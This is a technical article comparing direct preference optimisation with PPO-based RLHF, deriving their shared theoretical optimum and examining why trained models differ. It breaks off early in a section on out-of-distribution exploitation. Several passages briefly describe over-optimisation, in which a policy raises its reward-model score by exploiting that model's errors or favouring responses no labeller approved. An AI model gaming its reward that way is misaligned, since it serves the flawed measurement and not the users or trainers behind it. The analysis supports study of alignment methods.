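# Direct preference optimisation and PPO-based RLHF: why one theoretical optimum yields different trained models

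## Two ways to train a language model on preference comparisons

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. People, or other models standing in for them, compare responses to the same prompt, and a training algorithm then makes the language model more likely to produce the kind of response they preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict these preferences, then trains the language model to produce responses that the separate model scores highly, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the same objective that PPO-based RLHF maximises, so the two methods have the same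 best solution in theory, but in practice they can produce quite different models.

Such a stage is needed because pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, points out that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

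### Policies, prompts and comparisons

A prompt $x$ is the text a model receives, and a response $y$ is the text it generates in return. The model works one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

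In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy $\pi$ is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, so programs add log-probabilities instead (the total here is about −69).

Both methods normally begin with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model continues next-token training on those responses. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. One copy of the resulting model is the starting point for preference training. Another copy stays frozen as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and preference training penalises departures from it.

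The next step is to collect comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the approach to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people had trouble scoring consistently on an absolute scale, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. A preference dataset is therefore a list of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, each made up of a prompt, the response the labeller preferred and the one they rejected. Ouyang and colleagues collected many comparisons at once by having labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The labels are noisy, however, and their labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

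Noisy labels call for a probabilistic account of how they arise, and both methods normally use the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

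The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 5 and 4 give the same probability as rewards of 1 and 0. Adding any constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged and cannot be detected from comparisons.

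### PPO-based RLHF

The first stage fits a *reward model*, a network $r_\phi$ that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a supervised model by removing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and training the network to output a scalar instead. The fitting is by maximum likelihood: one looks for the parameters $\phi$ under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible, given the Bradley-Terry model. That amounts to minimising

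$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset. If the reward model puts the preferred response ahead by 1, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss; if it puts the rejected response ahead by 1, the pair adds 1.31. A fitted reward model is a decent predictor of human choices but hardly an oracle. In a cross-validation experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time.

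The second stage needs prompts but no further labels. It trains the policy to maximise the KL-regularised objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as $\pi$ moves probability onto responses that were rare under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response ten times as probable as under the reference policy is penalised by $0.1 \times \log 10$, or about 0.23 units of reward.

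Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for including the KL penalty. It encourages varied output and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, it also helped define the task, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy raises its score from the reward model by exploiting that model's errors.

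Maximising this objective is difficult because a response consists of discrete, sampled tokens, and one cannot differentiate through sampling. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, which estimates from trial and error how to change the policy. The usual algorithm is PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. When applied to language models, PPO repeats the following steps.

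1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate a response to each with the current policy.
2. Score every finished response with the reward model.
3. Subtract the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues charge it token by token, while the reward model's score arrives only at the end of the response.
4. Estimate the *advantage* of each token, that is, how much better things turned out than one would have expected at that point. The expectation comes from a *value function*, another network, which learns during training to predict the reward still to come.
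5. Update the policy so that tokens with positive advantage become more probable and tokens with negative advantage less so, within limits.

The limits in the last step are what distinguishes PPO from simpler methods. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the policy now, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and let $\hat{A}_t$ be the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

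$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the stated interval. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$. Once a token with positive advantage has become 20% more probable, raising it further earns nothing. Once a token with negative advantage has become 20% less probable, there is nothing to gain from lowering it further. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum leaves the loss from that move in full force. The algorithm can therefore take several gradient steps on one batch without wrecking the policy, after which it discards the batch and generates a new one. The clipping matters a good deal. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint on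 the update. The formula has lasted, too: *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same objective, with the same learned value function, as its account of PPO.

The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy. The clip compares the policy with itself a few gradient steps earlier, so a long run can still move it far in small steps. The KL penalty compares it with the frozen reference policy throughout training. Only the KL penalty appears in the objective and therefore affects which policy is best, while the clip affects whether and how training reaches that policy.

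The models that Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT had an extra term in their objective, which mixed in some ordinary pretraining to repair drops in performance on public benchmarks. The standard objective above omits this term, and DPO starts from that version.

### DPO

DPO goes through the preference dataset much as supervised training would, without a reward model, value function or sampling loop. For each triple, it computes a loss from four log-probabilities: those of the preferred and rejected responses under both the policy in training and the reference policy.

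For either response, the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the reference policy, multiplied by $\beta$, is the *implicit reward*:

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less so. The implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one is the *margin*. The loss is the logistic loss of the margin, averaged over the data:

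$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Suppose the preferred response has a log-probability of −42 under the reference policy and the rejected one has −44. Training starts from a copy of the reference policy, so both implicit rewards and the margin start at 0, and the loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69. After some training steps, the policy assigns the two responses log-probabilities of −40 and −45. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are now 0.2 and −0.1, the margin is 0.3 and the loss has fallen to 0.55. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this margin implies a probability of 0.57 that the labeller would choose the preferred response.

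This loss has the same formula as the reward model's loss, with the implicit reward in place of $r_\phi$. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this equivalence. Rafailov and colleagues justify the substitution with an exact expression for the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective.

The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with each pair weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ (and an overall factor of $\beta$). Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly therefore get more weight. A pair with a margin of 3 gets a weight of about 0.05, while one with a margin of −3 gets about 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder loss that raised one probability and lowered the other without this weight, and on summarisation it made the model repeat a single word.

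The coefficient $\beta$ has the same role as before, though this is less obvious from the formula. To reach a margin of 1, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 when $\beta = 0.1$, but only by 2 when $\beta = 0.5$. A larger $\beta$ therefore lets the policy fit the labels while staying closer to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

The DPO recipe assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset. Often another model generated them, because people want to reuse public datasets. If the original supervised model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a substitute on the preferred responses in the dataset, which narrows the mismatch between the reference policy and the data.

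### What each method needs

The practical attraction of DPO is plain from a list of requirements.

| | PPO-based RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Models in memory during policy training | Four: policy, reference policy, reward model, value function | Two: policy and reference policy |
| Does the model generate text during training? | Yes, new responses for every batch | No |
| Where does the KL term apply? | To responses sampled from the current policy | No separate term; the ratio to the reference policy enters the loss only at responses in the dataset |
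| Data | Comparisons for the reward model, then prompts without labels | Comparisons only |

DPO can train with one model in memory instead of two. Its reference policy and responses never change, so one can compute the reference log-probabilities once and store them. PPO can't do this because it generates new responses for each batch.

The table also shows that the two methods use different kinds of data. *On-policy* data are responses sampled from the model in training. *Offline* data exist before training starts and stay fixed. DPO in its basic form is wholly offline. PPO-based RLHF, often loosely called "online", is a mixture. The policy learns from its own fresh responses, but the reward model that scores them may have learned from a fixed set of comparisons. New comparisons can also be collected during training. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept sending new samples to labellers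 and refitted the reward model 19 times. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from supervised models and some from models already trained with PPO. DPO also has iterative versions, in which the current model generates new pairs and a reward model or a judge labels them.

The row on the KL term is probably the most important of the four. If a policy begins to favour a peculiar response during PPO training, it will probably sample that response in a later batch, where the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. The DPO loss has no term for a response outside the dataset. Training still changes that response's probability, but only indirectly, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one and the same network parameters produce them all.

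If training reaches the best policy in both cases, DPO and PPO-based RLHF should differ only in compute and convenience, and DPO should be the clear choice. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, describe the two methods as designed for the same regularised objective. The standard presentation has not changed since. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, introduces DPO under the heading "DPO from the KL-Control Solution". Yet Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, observed that the most successful products at the time, including ChatGPT and Claude, had used PPO, while DPO often had the strongest results on academic benchmarks. Why do the trained models differ if both methods aim at the same policy?

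## The optimum that both methods share, and what the proof assumes

The claim that both methods aim at the same policy rests on about a page of algebra. The first half derives the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective for a given reward. The second half inverts that result to find the reward for which a given policy would be optimal. Rafailov and colleagues took the first half from earlier work and used the second to derive the DPO loss.

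### From a reward to its best policy

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation, so that a policy is just a list of probabilities $\pi(y)$. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

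This is nearly a KL divergence. The only trouble is that the terms in the denominator don't add up to one, so they don't form a policy. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, cures that:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

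The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same rearrangement, written as a loss to minimise, to introduce DPO. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the only maximiser is $\pi^*$, the optimum that both methods share. It is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

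Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference policy | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 1.733$, and dividing it by that total gives the fifth. The best policy scores $\log 1.733$, or 0.55, on the objective, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy. Putting all the probability on A gives the full reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of $\log 2$, or 0.31. Where the optimum lies between these two extremes depends on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. The optimal probability of A is 0.53 with $\beta = 10$ and more than 0.999 with $\beta = 0.1$.

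Nobody can fill in such a table for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and $Z$ is a sum over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation. PPO therefore approaches $\pi^*$ by trial and error.

### From a policy back to its reward

DPO gets round $Z$ by solving the formula for the reward instead. With the prompt restored, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

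$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. In the example it comes to 0.45 for A, −0.55 for B and −1.55 for C, which are the original rewards, each lowered by $\log Z = 0.55$. The second term is unknown, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's:

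$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

For A and B, the right-hand side is $\log(0.784/0.5) - \log(0.173/0.3) = 0.45 + 0.55 = 1$, which equals the difference between their rewards.

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on reward differences, so the probability of a labeller's choice is the sigmoid of the right-hand side, which contains no reward term. DPO then replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained. With the preferred response as $y_1$ and the rejected one as $y_2$, the right-hand side becomes the margin $m_\theta$. Fitting the policy to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$, which is the DPO loss.

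Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, using the implicit reward in place of a reward model still allows every reward function to be expressed, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt has no effect on comparisons, and it leaves the best policy unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula for $\pi^*$ by the same factor. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward function is a change of this kind, and it leaves a function of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

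It remains to check where the loss comes to rest. Suppose labellers choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $p$, and that the data contain this comparison a great many times. If $m$ is the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$, the average loss on the pair is $-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$. Its slope is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest when

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the same result for preferences of any kind: the best predictor under this loss is the log-odds of the preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the reward difference. Labellers in the example choose A over B 73% of the time, and the other 27% of the labels keep the margin from growing beyond 1. The same holds for B and C. Those two margins and the requirement that the probabilities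 sum to one again give 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042.

### Premises for agreeing and premises for being right

The two methods *agree* if they arrive at the same policy, and they are *right* if that policy maximises the true reward (the one behind the labellers' choices) minus the KL penalty. Discussions of this result often treat these as one question.

| Premise | Needed to agree? | Needed to be right? |
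|---|---|---|
| Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with a single reward | No | Yes |
| Comparisons link all the responses that the reference policy can produce | Yes | Yes |
| Unlimited data | No, if the fitted reward is finite and unique | Yes |
| The reward model and the policy can both represent the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Both optimisations reach the exact optimum | Yes | Yes |
| Both methods use the same $\beta$ and reference policy | Yes | These choices define which policy is right |

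The links between responses can be indirect. In the example, comparisons of A with B and of B with C were enough to determine the whole policy. If the data compare only A with B, the ratio of their probabilities must be about 4.5 to 1, but C can have any probability. The policies (0.78, 0.17, 0.04) and (0.41, 0.09, 0.50) therefore have the same DPO loss. These data don't determine a reward model's score for C either, so that score depends on how the network generalises. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the requirement as a condition on a graph, in which the comparisons for each prompt must connect all the responses.

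The two methods can still agree when data is limited. If 80 of 100 labellers happen to choose A over B, the reward model learns a difference of $\log 4$, or 1.39, instead of the true value of 1, and DPO learns the same margin. But they agree only if the fit has a finite solution. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) observe in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the reward model has one if every response wins at least one comparison against every other. Most preference datasets fall far short of this. They usually record one label for each pair, and when all the labels on a pair favour the same response, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit.

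The two methods share an optimum even if the labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, which matters only for whether the learned reward is correct. The reward model and the DPO policy minimise the same function, so the values that the reward model learns as reward differences are the ones DPO learns as margins. PPO, if it succeeds, then finds the best policy for the learned reward.

### Agreement on the wrong reward

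Real labellers do not share a single reward. Suppose that three quarters of users prefer a concise answer to a detailed one by a reward difference of 1, and that the other quarter need the detail and prefer it by 6. The detailed answer then has the higher average reward, by 0.75. But a labeller drawn at random chooses the concise answer with probability $0.75\,\sigma(1) + 0.25\,\sigma(-6) = 0.549$. The sigmoid flattens out at large reward differences, so the labels barely reflect how much more the minority cares. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels puts the concise answer ahead by 0.20.

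Both methods now produce the same wrong policy. If the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one half and $\beta = 1$, PPO-based RLHF and DPO both give the concise answer a probability of 0.55. The best policy for the users' average reward would give it 0.32.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the labels would look the same if every user preferred the concise answer by only 0.20. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, with two or more types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average reward without some information about who gave each label.

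Gölz and colleagues analyse how bad the outcome can be when each user chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model and training fits a single reward to the pooled choices, as if they came from one "mythical user" who may resemble nobody. They define *distortion* as the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy. Its worst case depends on how sharply users' choices respond to utility, a parameter I write as $b$ to distinguish it from the KL penalty. With no limit on the distance from the reference policy, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least roughly $b$ and at most of the order of $b^2$. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in $b$. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't predict the distortion on a typical dataset. The analysis treats DPO as equivalent to RLHF and gives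 it the same distortion.

Bradley-Terry can also fail because it requires log-odds to add up along a chain. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. If A in fact beats C only 73% of the time, the ranking is still consistent, but no set of rewards reproduces all three figures. When the data contain each comparison equally often, the best fit, which both the reward model and DPO reach, puts neighbouring responses about 0.68 apart in reward. This implies 66% for the neighbouring pairs and 80% for A against C.

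Wills and colleagues measure this kind of failure with triangle-curl, the average squared sum of the log-odds around a triangle of responses. It is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. They show that a larger network can remove the error caused by limited capacity but does not reduce the error from triangle-curl.

### IPO has a different target

Azar, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identify two approximations in RLHF. It replaces preferences between pairs with a reward for each response, and it assumes the reward model is accurate on responses unlike those in the data. They say DPO avoids the second approximation. Their own method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), avoids both.

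IPO starts from a more general objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\Big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the policy that generated the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that choosing the inverse of the sigmoid for $\Psi$ gives standard RLHF and DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this choice turns each preference probability back into $r(y) - r(y')$, and the second reward averages to a constant, which does not affect the best policy.

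In IPO, $\Psi$ leaves the probability as it is. Write $w(y)$ for the average probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. The objective is then the average of $w$ minus the KL penalty, which is the RLHF objective with $w$ in place of $r$. No new derivation is necessary, and the optimum, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also gives, is

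$$\pi^*_{\text{IPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(w(y)/\beta\big)$$

To train towards it, IPO uses a squared loss on the margin, in the scaling adopted by the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(m_\theta - \tfrac{1}{2})^2\big]$$

It is not obvious that pulling every margin towards one half should produce a policy based on win probabilities. The labels do the work. Let $\hat r(y)$ be the implicit reward, and draw $y$ and $y'$ independently from $\mu$. The margin is $\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')$ when the labeller prefers $y$, and minus that when the labeller prefers $y'$. Expanding the square and averaging over the labels gives

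$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(2p(y\succ y') - 1)(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))\big] + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The first term is twice the variance of $\hat r$ under $\mu$. The second is four times the covariance of $\hat r$ and $w$, because $w$ averages one half. Completing the square leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu\big(\hat r(y) - w(y)\big) + \text{constant}$$

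The loss is therefore lowest when the implicit reward equals the win probability plus a constant, which is the optimum above. This argument does not use the Bradley-Terry model.

So IPO's optimum has the same form as RLHF's, but it need not be the same policy. If the reference policy generated the dataset in the three-response example, the win probabilities of A, B and C are 0.645, 0.431 and 0.240. With $\beta = 1$, IPO's optimum is then (0.57, 0.28, 0.15), much closer to the reference policy than the RLHF optimum of (0.78, 0.17, 0.04). A smaller $\beta$ in IPO would narrow the difference but not remove it. The rewards are equally spaced, while the win probabilities differ by 0.215 between A and B and by 0.190 between B and C, and changing $\beta$ scales both gaps by the same factor. IPO's optimum also depends on $\mu$. If the dataset had drawn the three responses equally often, the gaps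 would be equal, and a suitable $\beta$ would reproduce the RLHF policy exactly.

When every label on a pair favours the same response, IPO has a finite target and DPO does not. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* presents this as the main attraction of the squared loss, because it keeps the policy's log-ratios near the reference policy's. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO restrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, not either probability itself. IPO therefore needs linked comparisons as much as DPO does.

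### Does a bad reference policy break the equivalence?

Yang and colleagues argue that the standard proof also relies on an unstated assumption about the reference policy. Let $\delta_\pi$ be $\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi(y_l\mid x)$, which is positive when the policy $\pi$ is more likely to produce the preferred response $y_w$ than the rejected response $y_l$. The formula for the shared optimum implies that $\delta_{\pi^*}$ equals $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$.

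If the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, the reward term cannot offset this preference, and $\delta_{\pi^*}$ stays at or below zero. Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*} > 0$ for every pair in the dataset. Otherwise, they say, RLHF converges to $\pi^*$ while DPO keeps improving on the reference policy and ends at a different policy.

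A small case is enough to test this. Let the reference policy give the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9, with a reward difference of 1 and $\beta = 1$. Then $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ is −2.20, below the threshold of −1. The RLHF optimum gives the preferred response a probability of $0.1e/(0.1e + 0.9)$, or 0.23. With this reward difference, 73% of labellers choose the preferred response, so the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1. $\delta_\pi$ is then −1.20, which also gives the preferred response a probability of 0.23.

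| Policy | Probability of the preferred response | Average DPO loss | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.100 |
| Shared optimum | 0.23 | 0.582 | 0.159 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.696 | −0.011 |

(The last column sets the two rewards at 1 and 0.) DPO does not raise the preferred response's probability until the two responses are equally likely, because that would leave the DPO loss slightly worse than before training, and the RLHF objective worse too. The condition holds when the shared optimum still ranks the pair against the labellers' preference, not when the methods' optima differ.

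To show that DPO and RLHF have different optima, Yang and colleagues start at $\pi^*$, shift a little probability towards the preferred response in an offending pair, and calculate that the DPO loss falls. But their calculation wrongly counts only the labels in which the higher-reward response won. In the example, the lower-reward response wins in 27% of labels, and the loss on those rises by enough to cancel that fall, to first order. The calculation also doesn't use the condition it is supposed to depend on, because $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ drops out of the final expression. If the step were valid, it would show that $\pi^*$ is not optimal for DPO under any reference policy, which would contradict the other half of the theorem.

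In a clarification, they add that the DPO loss always falls as $\delta_\pi$ rises, so its optimum lies at infinity. This is true when all the labels on a pair agree. But it then holds for both good and bad reference policies, and a reward model fitted to the same labels also diverges.

Their argument about gradients is a little stronger, although it is wrong about the start of training. They say that the gradient is small and training stalls when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, but every margin starts at zero, so every pair starts with a weight of one half. The weight then shrinks as the margin grows, and it can become tiny for extreme pairs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model in their experiments, $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ has a standard deviation of 46.69 across pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair that starts one standard deviation below zero has a weight under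 0.01 by the time its two responses are equally probable. DPO would therefore take a long time to reverse such a ranking, and PPO would not reverse it with a reward difference of 1.

The paper's appendix acknowledges that RLHF also produces a policy that favours the rejected response in these cases, and describes this as the optimal trade-off between reward and KL penalty. It argues that RLHF still differs from DPO because one can see the trade-off and adjust $\beta$ or improve the reward model, whereas DPO's loss curve gives no warning. A falling DPO loss can indeed accompany a wrong ranking, but so can a rising PPO objective, and adjusting $\beta$ works equally well for both methods. With $\beta = 0.25$ in the example above, both optima give the preferred response a probability of 0.86.

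Yang and colleagues estimate that the shared optimum ranks 45.5% of pairs wrongly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$. I would treat this figure with caution because their reward scores are probably not on the scale that the formula requires. They report that the reward difference divided by $\beta$ averages 0.20, so the difference itself averages 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers would choose almost at random between responses whose rewards differ by so little.

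The paper also proposes a remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which subtracts an extra amount from each margin so that training has to push the preferred response further. It was tested with a reference policy deliberately weakened by fine-tuning on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, DPO had length-controlled win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO had 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is decent evidence that the extra margin helps when the reference policy is poor. The experiment included no PPO run, so it has no bearing on whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent.

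### Ranking accuracy

The fact that the shared optimum can rank pairs wrongly was already in print two years earlier. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derived a formula for the policy that results from perfectly optimising either the DPO or the RLHF objective:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

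where $\alpha$ is the proportion of raters who prefer $y_w$. For the reference policy of 0.1 and 0.9 it gives a ratio of $0.111 \times 2.718$, or 0.30, which is 0.23 against 0.77 once more.

They were studying *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. A pair can pass this test without having a positive margin, and can have a positive margin without passing it. A positive margin means only that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is higher than it was under the reference policy. Wills and colleagues give the same warning about their own accuracy measure, which also counts improvements relative to the reference policy.

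Most of the models that Chen and colleagues examined had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. They also used the formula to calculate the accuracy that perfect optimisation would have achieved on one dataset, AlpacaFarm, for a range of $\beta$ values. Zephyr-7B-DPO had a ranking accuracy of 42%, against a median ideal of 99%. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was trained with RLHF, had an accuracy of 40%, also against a median ideal of 99%. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the response raised the two models' accuracy only to 54% and 53% respectively.

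These high ideal accuracies seem at odds with Yang and colleagues' estimate that the optimum would get 45.5% of pairs wrong. The models and data differ, but much of the discrepancy probably comes from different estimates of how strong the preferences are. If three quarters of raters prefer a response and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula adds 11 to $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, whereas Yang and colleagues add 0.20 on average.

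These models were therefore far from the optimum that the proof describes. Chen and colleagues blame the DPO loss, which they found rarely corrects the reference model's wrong rankings, even on the training data. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the RLHF models in their sample did no better. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Preferred responses tend to be longer, and a longer response has a lower total probability regardless of quality. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's own output to a baseline's. Once the model had moved far enough from the reference policy, the two moved in opposite directions.

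## Out-of-distribution exploitation: what a finite dataset leaves undecided

The comparisons in real preference datasets don't link every possible response, and the labels don't keep every reward difference finite. The shared optimum is therefore not the only solution, and many policies fit the data equally well. An *out-of-distribution response* is one unlike those in the comparison data, so the data do not determine its value. Training can settle on a policy that has a low loss but favours such responses, which no labeller has approved.

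### Different policies with the same loss

For a single comparison, the DPO loss is

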